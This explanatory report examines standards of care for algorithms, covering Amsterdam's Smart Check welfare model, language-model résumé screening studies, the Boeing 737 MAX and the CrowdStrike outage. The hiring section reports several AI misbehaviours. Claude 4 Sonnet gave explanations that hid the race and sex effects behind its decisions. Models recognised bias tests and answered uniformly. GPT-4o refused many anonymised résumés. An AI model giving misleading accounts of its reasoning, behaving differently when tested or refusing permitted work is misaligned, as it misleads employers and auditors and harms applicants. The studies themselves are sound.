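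The correction worked on the city's chosen measure, and Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. However, the gap in the false discovery rate grew. The gap in the false positive rate between full-time parents and other people also grew, which the city did not notice because it had not considered whether applicants had children in its bias analysis.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned officials about this kind of side effect. He wrote that fair treatment of migrants overall did not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes. One can keep dividing groups this way almost indefinitely, and they soon become too small to test.

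The city was more confident in its entry for *Researchworthiness* in the national Algorithm Register. It wrote that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judged applications better than a member of staff. The entry was last changed in September 2025 and still contains both statements, although it now lists the model as "out of use".

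### The 2023 pilot

The live pilot ran between April and August 2023. Citing the city's evaluation, Çapkurt (2025) reports in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them (26%). In ordinary work, caseworkers had flagged about 7% of people. A member of staff went through a six-question checklist for each flagged application before deciding whether to pass it to an investigator.

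Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations, while the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. The bias had also returned, in most cases against the opposite groups. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and more likely to wrongly flag a Dutch national than a foreigner. Caseworkers had tended to wrongly flag the same groups.

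The city's evaluation was more favorable about the model's performance. According to Çapkurt, vice-chair of the commission that had approved the project, the evaluation concluded that the model selected applications more effectively than staff did. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, adds that the number of false positives fell, which is hard to reconcile with so many more flags. The model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so the city had no human decisions from the same months to compare it with. Any claim of better performance therefore rests on a comparison with earlier periods.

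The evidence of bias was also limited. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and men and women applied in equal numbers, a 22% gap would mean that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size more than one time in ten. The pilot gave reason for concern, but it was probably too small to show whether the model was biased. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year of testing.

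Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council agreed in April 2024 to end the project. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It said it stopped because it could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt objects that nobody can do this, and that the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to minimise it. The city's test would also have required its caseworkers to stop, since bias in their decisions cannot be ruled out with certainty either.

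### What the city left out

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that Amsterdam followed every piece of advice in the responsible-AI playbook. The model failed anyway, which would strongly support Becker if that claim were right. But the city neglected an older recommendation, to train and test a model on cases like those it will be used on.

Investigators had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, because the city had drawn the cases from people already under suspicion. A hypothetical model illustrates the effect this can have. It catches 60% of the applications that deserve investigation and wrongly flags 30% of the rest.

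| | 1,000 cases, half worth investigating | 1,000 cases, 7% worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 300 | 42 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 279 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 87% |

The model distinguishes the two kinds of application equally well in both columns, but in the second it would be nearly useless to an investigator. The 7% of applications that caseworkers flagged is only a rough estimate of the share that deserved a closer look, but it differed so much from the training data that the team should have expected the model to flag far too many applications. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold of 0.56 was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

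A higher threshold would not necessarily have removed the new bias, which Lighthouse Reports finds harder to explain. The correction may have suited the past cases but not the people who applied in 2023. The training data also contained nothing about people who had never been investigated, and reweighting cannot add that information. To get it, the city would have needed to investigate a random sample of applicants, which is intrusive for people under no suspicion but would have shown how common errors were.

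The team also did not correct the bias it had found by sex, only the one by nationality. City council members learned of the project after years of work, in the month the pilot was due to begin. Çapkurt also found it unclear whether the city told applicants why the model had flagged them.

So the pilot's excess flags are weak evidence against best practice, because the city had not fully followed it. The return of the bias is better evidence for Becker's view, since it came after the city had run the tests and made the correction that the field recommends.

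### Rotterdam and France

Rotterdam's welfare model shows what can happen without those tests. The city used it to rank welfare recipients for investigation, partly by their clothing and their fluency in Dutch. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. In 2023, the newsroom's analysis found the model biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch, among others, and the city suspended it. Rotterdam was already using its model on recipients when journalists checked it, whereas Amsterdam found the fault in its own model during a pilot of a few months.

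France's family benefits agency, CNAF, likewise confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its scoring model for bias. In October 2024, a group of organisations asked the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, to ban the model. By January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), the group included 25 organisations and the national ombudsman had sent the court an opinion confirming serious discrimination.

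According to a statement by the coalition, published by the trade union federation Solidaires, the agency acknowledged the algorithm's discriminatory effects in an internal study in 2025. La Quadrature du Net (2026) says in a court filing that the study covered both the 2018 model and the one that replaced it in January 2026. Cnaf has also set up an ethics committee that includes claimants' associations, and adopted a charter for its use of algorithms. Outsiders had to go to court while the 2018 model was still in use, whereas Amsterdam's team had the results of its own bias test before the first live application.

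### Whether the city should have built it at all

Some critics had objections to Smart Check that better data would not have resolved. In March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, the Participation Council told the city to stop. It objected to features such as year of birth, to the lack of democratic control, and to processing everyone's personal data to find a few offenders. By its figures, only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so it called the algorithm "disproportionate".

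The city removed year of birth from the model, but no adjustment to the model could resolve the complaint about proportionality. Officials might have replied that they were looking for honest mistakes as well as fraud, and that caseworkers already read every application. A bias test cannot determine whether scoring people adds much to that intrusion, which is a question about what a government may do to its citizens. De Koning thought the council was too emotional ever to support the plan. But its members had correctly identified the risk of discrimination, and the city had consulted them only after it had a plan.

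De Zwart granted that the city had used "all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" and still thought the project "fundamentally a bad idea". He doubted that a government has the right to judge people by predictions based on past behaviour. In November 2023 he also advised the city that it had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. A model that spared many people a needless investigation would have weakened this second argument, but not the first. De Zwart suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

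When Amsterdam cancelled Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whom its own tests had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. One answer is that a fault in a single model affects every application in the city, while caseworkers differ and a colleague may catch a mistake. But a model's uniformity also makes its bias easier to measure and change. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council did not defend the caseworkers, and said her group had always called the existing system discriminatory.

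The comparison with caseworkers matters for any standard of care because refusing to use a tool can also harm people. If Smart Check had been less biased than the caseworkers it replaced, cancelling it would have made applicants worse off, but the pilot did not show that it was less biased.

Groot Wassink did propose measuring bias among caseworkers. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter to the city council from 2024, he conceded that the city could not prevent bias in its staff, since everyone has some. He announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. These checks could reveal whom caseworkers wrongly suspect and whom they overlook, and would produce the kind of data that Smart Check's developers had lacked. The city also promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but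 by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

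## Language models that screen job applicants

Amsterdam spent years building a model for one kind of decision, and Amazon had to train its abandoned recruiting tool on ten years of résumés. An employer can start screening applicants in an afternoon just by writing a prompt for a general language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which nobody built for hiring.

### How the screening works

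In the simplest arrangement, the employer's software sends the model an instruction, a job description and one résumé. In an experiment for *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used a typical instruction, telling the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether the candidate should get a phone interview. An employer can also ask for a score and shortlist the highest scorers, or send several résumés at once and ask for a ranking. According to *BiasLab* (2026), recruiters also use general models in less structured ways, asking for summaries of candidates and for help in drafting the criteria.

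A language model learns from huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, and picks up the prejudices in it. It contains no line about race or sex that an engineer could find and delete. Developers and employers therefore rely mainly on four precautions:

- Developers use preference training, in which people compare the model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer.
- Employers add a sentence to the prompt that tells the model not to discriminate. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, describe this as widely adopted, because it requires no access to the model's internals.
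- Employers remove names from the résumés.
- Testers submit the same résumé under different names and compare the answers.

Human recruiters are not a neutral alternative to a biased model. Economists used such paired résumés to test human employers long before language models existed. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an American experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than applicants with distinctively white names.

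### Prejudice against a dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave an early warning about these precautions in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). They tested twelve versions of five models that are now old: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They varied the dialect instead of a name, using 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation began "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be", never mentioning race, and measured the probability the model gave to various next words. Unrelated tweets in the two dialects gave similar results.

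The models linked African American English with words like "lazy", "dirty" and "ignorant". They matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs such as professor or economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When the researchers said the defendant had committed murder, the models chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English.

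When Hofmann and colleagues asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only favourable adjectives. To see the effect of preference training, they compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which had not been trained this way. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the adjectives for African Americans scored −0.22 with GPT-3 and 1.05 with GPT-3.5. The adjectives for speakers of the dialect scored −1.15 with GPT-3 and −1.03 with GPT-3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

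In Hofmann and colleagues' explanation, developers and the people who rate answers recognise open racism, so they filter it out or mark it down. Few of them know about prejudice against a dialect, and the usual tests looked only for open racism. This resembles the gap in the ACM's Code, which has no instruction to question a practice that everyone recommends. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and preference training may not have been the only difference between them.

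Later work suggests that the problem persisted after those models. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which replace human raters during preference training, often give lower scores to text in African American English. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026) found that extra training reduced the bias for some traits when a model judged tweets one at a time, but not consistently when it compared two dialects directly. The effect on hiring is harder to judge, because most people write their résumés in standard English. The bias would matter more if an employer used a model to assess transcribed interviews or applicants' social media posts.

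### When the prompt looks like a real one

Earlier studies had found that simply instructing a model not to be biased worked well in paired-résumé tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this still worked when the prompt looked more like an employer's. They took up to 120 real résumés from information technology, gave each one names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and asked the model whether to interview the candidate.

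Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the longest ran to several paragraphs on fair hiring. Another forbade discrimination in either direction, including in favour of historically disadvantaged groups. In the realistic version, Karvonen and Marks added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table gives the gap in interview rates between Black and White applicants in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means the model favoured Black applicants.

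| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's company details | With details and internal correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | no access |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | no access |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | no access |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |

Where clear gaps appeared, the models favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. The gaps by sex were usually smaller, though GPT-4o favoured women by 3.8 points even with the simple prompt, so the instructions had not fully removed the gaps by sex either. The largest gap by race was 14.9 points, for Mistral. The instruction that forbade favouring either group left gaps by race of 7 to 11 points in the three commercial models.

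Nobody knows exactly why the instructions failed. The gaps stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted the praise for staff diversity from the Meta careers page text, so that praise probably wasn't the main cause. The gaps also appeared with text from General Motors and Palantir.

The acceptance rates in the paper may partly explain this. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants under the simple prompt, but 40% with Meta's details. When a model accepts almost everyone, few candidates are borderline, and a slight preference can change the result only for those. The commercial models also accepted most applicants, and the gaps shrank, when the researchers asked them to give a short reason before answering. The gaps grew again when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10%. Under one instruction, GPT-4o then accepted 12.6% of Black applicants and 6.3% of White applicants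 with the same résumés.

Acceptance rates can't fully explain the difference in gaps. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 79% of applicants under one simple prompt and 82% under one realistic prompt, but the gap was half a percentage point under the first and 7.5 points under the second.

An employer would not have noticed the bias by reading the models' explanations. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either. In one case it accepted "Tamika Williams" for twenty years of solid experience and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company.

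### Changing the model instead of the prompt

An anti-bias instruction asks a model to ignore information that it still has. Karvonen and Marks tried to neutralise the information itself. At each step, a language model represents what it is reading as a long list of numbers, called activations. Their correction works as follows:

1. They ran the model on short invented texts that signalled different races, and averaged the activations for each group.
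2. They subtracted one average from the other and rescaled the result. This gave a direction *u*, along which the activations differ by race.
3. They found the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model read a real résumé, they moved its activations *v* to the midpoint and left everything else alone.

In symbols, the new activations are

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*) *u*

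where *v*·*u* is the résumé's position along the direction. If White-sounding texts average 4 and Black-sounding texts average 2, every résumé ends up at 3. The researchers did the same for sex.

The last column of the table shows that the correction nearly removed the average gap by race. It also worked when the only clue to an applicant's race was membership of a college's alumni network, which matters because an employer who deletes names may well leave colleges in. Without the correction, Mistral favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points.

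Karvonen and Marks write that the remaining bias was always below 2.5%, but this is true only of the averages, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Under individual instructions, the corrected Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points in one test and applicants linked to the mostly White colleges by 4.5 in another. Some of that may be chance, because there were so few résumés.

The correction also had side effects. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67%, more than it would have if White applicants had been accepted at the rate Black applicants already were. Nobody checked whether the corrected models chose better candidates. Employers can use the method only on models whose internals they can access, which rules out the commercial ones.

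### Newer models and smaller gaps

Several studies from 2026 found much smaller gaps by race, or none. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of profiles each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no detectable gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured Black names by 0.7 points. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, and most later models favoured women. One possible reason for these reversals is that developers overcorrected when they trained their models against an old prejudice.

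Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested mostly newer and larger models. Three were commercial (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5) and two were open-weight (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3). Across 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference. In hiring, the gap in shortlisting was 0.2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The models shortlisted 56% of applicants, so the small gap can't be explained by nearly everyone passing. When the researchers planted artificial gaps in the triage data to check their method, it reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest.

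These are good results, but they don't show that developers have fixed the fault Karvonen and Marks found. Gao and colleagues gave the firm's name and location but no description of its culture, and Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts minimal. The newer models may be fairer, or the prompts may have been too simple to bring out the gaps. Someone would have to run the 2025 prompts on the 2026 models to find out.

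Other recent experiments did find differences, in more than one direction. Hoffstedde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B on 60 Japanese résumés. Women scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale than men with the same qualifications. Instructing the models to ignore sex did not meaningfully change this gap, but removing the name almost eliminated it. However, GPT-4o refused to process 42% of the résumés in which a privacy filter had replaced the name with a placeholder.

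Removing names worked less well in Singapore. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on résumés that omitted names but still listed languages, hobbies and volunteering. The models could identify ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages, and they tended to favour applicants whose details were typical of Chinese and White men. Asking the models for explanations sometimes widened the gaps.

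Keita and colleagues asked five mostly older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate salaries, and the estimates were 1% to 3% higher for men. The men's résumés also used words like "decisive" where the women's used "empathetic", and this wording accounted for much of the difference. A model may therefore favour women when it selects people to interview but favour men when it suggests salaries.

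### Whether a better test was within reach

The common paired-résumé test is too easy in at least two ways. It can leave out details that an employer would include, and its purpose can be obvious. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models one profile under four names and later asked what the request had been for, 89% of the answers described it as a fairness or bias test. The models also ranked all four candidates equal every time, which is no evidence of how they would rank real applicants, whose résumés differ.

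Researchers have published better methods. Karvonen and Marks released their prompts and code in 2025. Vohra and Ravikiran hid the comparison among profiles of varying quality, and only 2% of the models' unprompted answers described it as a bias test. They recommend testing several question formats, planting a known gap, and checking that each group gets equally strong applications. They added the last check after an apparent gap in their own data disappeared when they compared the groups on the same applications.

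An employer could afford most of this. Its task is easier than a researcher's because it needs to test only its own prompt on its own vacancies. In Gao and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers to the two profiles in 5.8% of pairs. At that rate, an employer would need about 2,300 pairs to measure a gap to within one percentage point. The 4,600 requests would cost $230 at an assumed five cents each. The analyst's time would cost more, and the employer would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the prompt or the supplier changed the model. By Hand's formula, this is a small burden for a company that screens thousands of people.

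Acting on a bad result is harder. An employer that uses a commercial model can delete names and irrelevant details, switch models or go back to human screening. Each of these may leave some bias, but the employer would at least know about the gap.

Becker's case is fairly strong on method. Until mid-2025, an employer who added a tested anti-bias instruction and ran the usual paired test was following sensible published advice, and could have had a gap of several points without knowing it. Since then a better test has been available, and a careful employer has had little excuse for relying on the old one. The evidence on harm is weaker, because every applicant in these experiments was invented. The direction of the bias also varied, so not all the experiments support Becker's claim that machine learning reinforces existing inequality. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, the applicants who lost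 interviews were mostly White and male.

### Mobley v. Workday

Job applicants are suing over hiring software, though not specifically over general language models. Derek Mobley alleges that tools sold by Workday disproportionately reject applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. One tool rates an applicant's skills as a "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" match, according to the court's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mobley argues that Workday acted as an employment agency or as the employers' agent, and the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law backed the claims, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In May 2025 the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over sue together, and more than 15,000 have joined. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and refuse the wider class actions the plaintiffs want, according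 to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday called itself a vendor that "made none of the decisions" and said that each customer switches on and configures the features. The class-action hearing is set for March 2027, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminated, or whether Workday is liable if they did.

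## Two software failures: the Boeing 737 MAX and the CrowdStrike update

It is often hard to say whether the makers of a biased model followed best practice, because the field is still working out how to test such models. Programmers have had much longer to agree on how to build ordinary software, so it is easier to tell whether a failure came from following accepted methods or from skipping them. Boeing's flight-control software for the 737 MAX and a 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike together show both kinds of failure. Machine learning caused neither, but the ACM's sentence on best practice covers all computing.

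### What MCAS did

Boeing designed the 737 MAX by fitting larger engines to an existing airliner. Its engineers found early on that the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose further up when the plane was already flying nose-high. They addressed this with aerodynamic changes and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described how MCAS worked in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

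1. A sensor on each side of the plane measured the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air.
2. If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and one sensor's reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. When the reading fell again, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they let go.

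A single bad sensor could therefore set it off. The sensor also had a record of poor reliability, according to *Software as a Profession* (Choi, 2020), which argues that the law should treat software developers as professionals.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Its left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than its right throughout the flight. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew countered every push until the last few. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Its left sensor had jumped to 59 degrees above the right.

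### The assumption about pilots

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. It classed this hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and so carried less strict safety requirements. Boeing justified the rating by assuming that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and act immediately to correct it. It also assumed that, if the movement continued, they would follow a memorised procedure to cut power to the motor that moved the stabiliser.

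Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate a sensor failure. On the real flights, the bad sensor also made the captain's control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and set off warnings that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which of several apparent emergencies to deal with first.

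The NTSB compared Boeing's assumption with preliminary findings from the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations. It also looked at the Lion Air plane's last flight before the accident, which had the same fault but a different crew. The pilots responded differently on all three flights, and none of their responses matched the assumption. The earlier Lion Air crew countered MCAS several times before the captain cut the power. He restored it, saw the problem return, and cut it again. The crew reached their destination by trimming the plane manually.

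The Ethiopian crash is even harder to reconcile with the assumption, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had already warned pilots. In November 2018 it had required that Boeing's flight manual describe the symptoms and stress that the trim power must stay off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the plane was still badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. The data suggest that the power was back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

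Boeing maintained that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and fix it with a longstanding procedure, as Koenig and Krisher reported in *Safety board*. The earlier Lion Air flight shows that a crew could do this, but not that crews would do it reliably or at once. The Flight Safety Foundation quoted the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that the crews in the two accidents "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would".

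### How much of this was accepted practice

A Boeing spokesman said in 2019 that the design and certification of MCAS, including its reliance on pilots as the final safeguard, had "followed accepted industry practices". Choi quotes the statement from a newspaper report. The statement is largely true of the assumption about pilots but more doubtful for the simulator tests and the single sensor. It does not rebut the charge that Boeing kept regulators uninformed.

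Boeing made the same assumption when it assessed flight controls on all its models. The assumption was consistent with two federal regulations, and in its guide to flight testing the FAA told manufacturers to assume that "the pilot will take immediate action". In a letter to the head of the FAA, the NTSB identified the assumptions in the FAA's guidance as a safety problem.

The simulator tests are a less clear case. The NTSB found that the FAA had given manufacturers no clear direction on how to allow for several alerts at once. Yet federal regulations already required alerts to be intelligible in that situation and required the safety analysis to consider what warnings a crew would receive. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts might affect pilots, but it did not accuse Boeing of breaking these rules.

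Boeing could have avoided relying on one sensor, since every plane already carried two. Its revised software made MCAS compare them. An FAA official told Congress that the new version cannot operate if the readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more (Shepardson, 2019). The readings differed by about 20 and 59 degrees on the two accident flights, so this check would have kept MCAS off on both. Engineers knew about designing for single-part failures long before the 737 MAX, and the FAA's guidance included it. But a "major" rating required less protection than a higher one, so the mistaken assumption about pilots probably made a second sensor seem less necessary.

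The charge of concealment is different in kind, because no accepted practice excuses concealment. Citing news reports, Choi writes that Boeing's team gave MCAS more control over the flight path late in the design, and that management failed to tell the FAA or airline pilots. Boeing re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after revising MCAS in March 2016, and kept the hazard rating. But if the news reports are right, outsiders who might have questioned that rating had not been told about the change. The ACM's Code requires professionals to report signs of major risk.

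The aviation industry also had reason to doubt its assumption. In 1996 an FAA team warned that the variety of alerts during a major failure could make it hard for a crew to identify the underlying fault. In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and industry found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors when operating a particular design, and called for better ways to check how people respond to failures. The guidance still in use dated from 1988. Hand's remark that a whole trade may lag applies better here than it did to the tugs, because the rule-makers had endorsed the outdated practice. Boeing could have improved on that practice without a new theory of human error, by failing a sensor in the simulator it was already using and watching what the pilots did.

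### How one update crashed millions of computers

The CrowdStrike fault was much simpler. The company's main product, Falcon, monitors customers' computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike changes the program itself only with a new release, but it also sends out small files that specify which behaviour the program should look for. One of these files caused the 19 July 2024 outage. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault through five steps.

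1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a version of Falcon that could detect a new kind of attack. A definitions file listed 21 fields of information for this purpose, but the program supplied only 20.
2. The company's tests did not expose the mismatch. The test files contained a wildcard in the 21st field, meaning that any value would do, so the program never had to look for the missing value. The first files sent to customers had the same wildcard.
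3. On 19 July the company sent out a file that for the first time contained a real criterion in the 21st field.
4. An automatic validator approved the file, because it checked it against the definitions, which said that there were 21 fields.
5. On customers' computers, the program tried to read a 21st entry from a list of 20. It had no *bounds check*, an instruction to confirm that an entry exists before reading it. It read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

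The update crashed more than 8 million computers worldwide, according to KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*. Banks and hospitals were among those affected. By 29 July, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online.

Programmers have long known to guard against reading past the end of a list, and the other precautions missing at CrowdStrike were not new either. The table compares CrowdStrike's practice before the outage with the changes it made afterwards.

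| Precaution | Before the outage | CrowdStrike's change |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the program supplies as many fields as the definitions list | missing | in production on 27 July |
| Check that an entry exists before reading it | missing | added on 25 July |
| Test every field with a real criterion | all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in field 21 | required for every field |
| Run every new set of criteria in the real program before release | only a trial set had gone through this test | required for every set |
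| Release to a few machines first | not done for these files | added, with checks between stages |

Any of the first four precautions could have prevented the crashes. A staged release would have limited the damage even if nobody knew what was wrong. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the computers that crashed, and stopped when they failed, the outage would have affected about 80,000 computers instead of more than 8 million.

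These precautions seem less burdensome now than they would have in June 2024. Adding one bounds check takes little time once the fault is known, but finding every place that needs one takes much longer. Staged releases also make some customers of a security company wait longer for protection against a new attack. But the faulty file crashed a computer the next time Windows reported a certain kind of communication between programs, so a short pause would probably have been enough to reveal the fault. Under Hand's formula, that delay seems a small burden compared with millions of crashed computers.

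CrowdStrike can reply that it followed a recognised process. It developed and tested the new feature by its standard methods, and it submits each release of the program for Microsoft's certification after testing it for stability and bad input. Those tests covered the program with the files that existed at the time. A file written five months later could still crash the certified program, and the company sent that file to customers with fewer checks. Other security companies may have handled such files in much the same way, which would make the lighter checking customary but still below what software engineers generally recommend.

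### Delta's lawsuit

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, disrupting travel for 1.4 million passengers. Delta puts the cost at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel. In October 2024 it sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court, accusing the company of having "cut corners" and avoided the testing it advertised, according to ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights*. The complaint also cited the lack of a staged release, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

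CrowdStrike filed its own suit on 25 October 2024, the same day as Delta's, blaming the number of cancellations on Delta's negligence, according to Security Management. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta had outdated systems and refused offers of help. Other airlines recovered faster, which supports the argument that Delta made its own losses worse but is irrelevant to whether CrowdStrike should have tested the file.

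On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue most of its case, including the claim of gross negligence. She noted Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error. At that stage she had to decide only whether Delta could try to prove the allegation, not whether it was true. KSL reports that CrowdStrike's lawyer expected to win, or to have damages limited to "single-digit millions of dollars".

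The two sides were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike filed its report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026. Passengers sued CrowdStrike separately for negligence. A federal court dismissed their case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026. Investors also lost a suit over the company's public statements, and that judgment is final, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*.

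Even a verdict for Delta might reveal little about the ordinary standard of care. Gross negligence is a much more serious lapse than a mere failure to take reasonable care, so a jury could find that CrowdStrike fell far below the standard without deciding exactly what it requires. If Delta lost the gross negligence claim, CrowdStrike's precautions might still have fallen short of the ordinary standard. CrowdStrike itself uses accepted practice as a benchmark, typically warranting that its cloud services will perform in line with "general industry standards" that reasonably apply.

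### Raise the bar or enforce it?

CrowdStrike's failure supports the objection to Becker that, when people already skip well-known precautions, getting them to take those may prevent more harm than asking for something better. An app that Iowa's Democratic Party used to report votes in 2020 is another example. Choi recounts that a small, inexperienced team built it in under two months, without independent testing, and that it failed on the night of the vote. The developers defended their effort as proportionate to a simple task. A more demanding code of ethics would probably not have helped a team with too little time or money for the usual tests.

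Whether enforcement or improvement does more good depends on how many organisations follow the accepted practice and how well it works when they do. Suppose that an industry would have 100 serious failures a year without any precautions. If *c* is the share of organisations that follow accepted practice, and *e* is the share of failures that the practice prevents among them, then

failures remaining = 100 × (1 − *c* × *e*)

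The table applies this to two invented industries. Both have 52 failures a year, but for different reasons.

| | Good practice, often ignored | Weak practice, nearly always followed |
|---|---|---|
| Share who follow it (*c*) | 60% | 96% |
| Share of failures it prevents (*e*) | 80% | 50% |
| Failures remaining | 52 | 52 |
| If more organisations follow it | 36 (*c* = 80%) | 50 (*c* = 100%) |
| If the practice improves by ten points | 46 (*e* = 90%) | 42 (*e* = 60%) |

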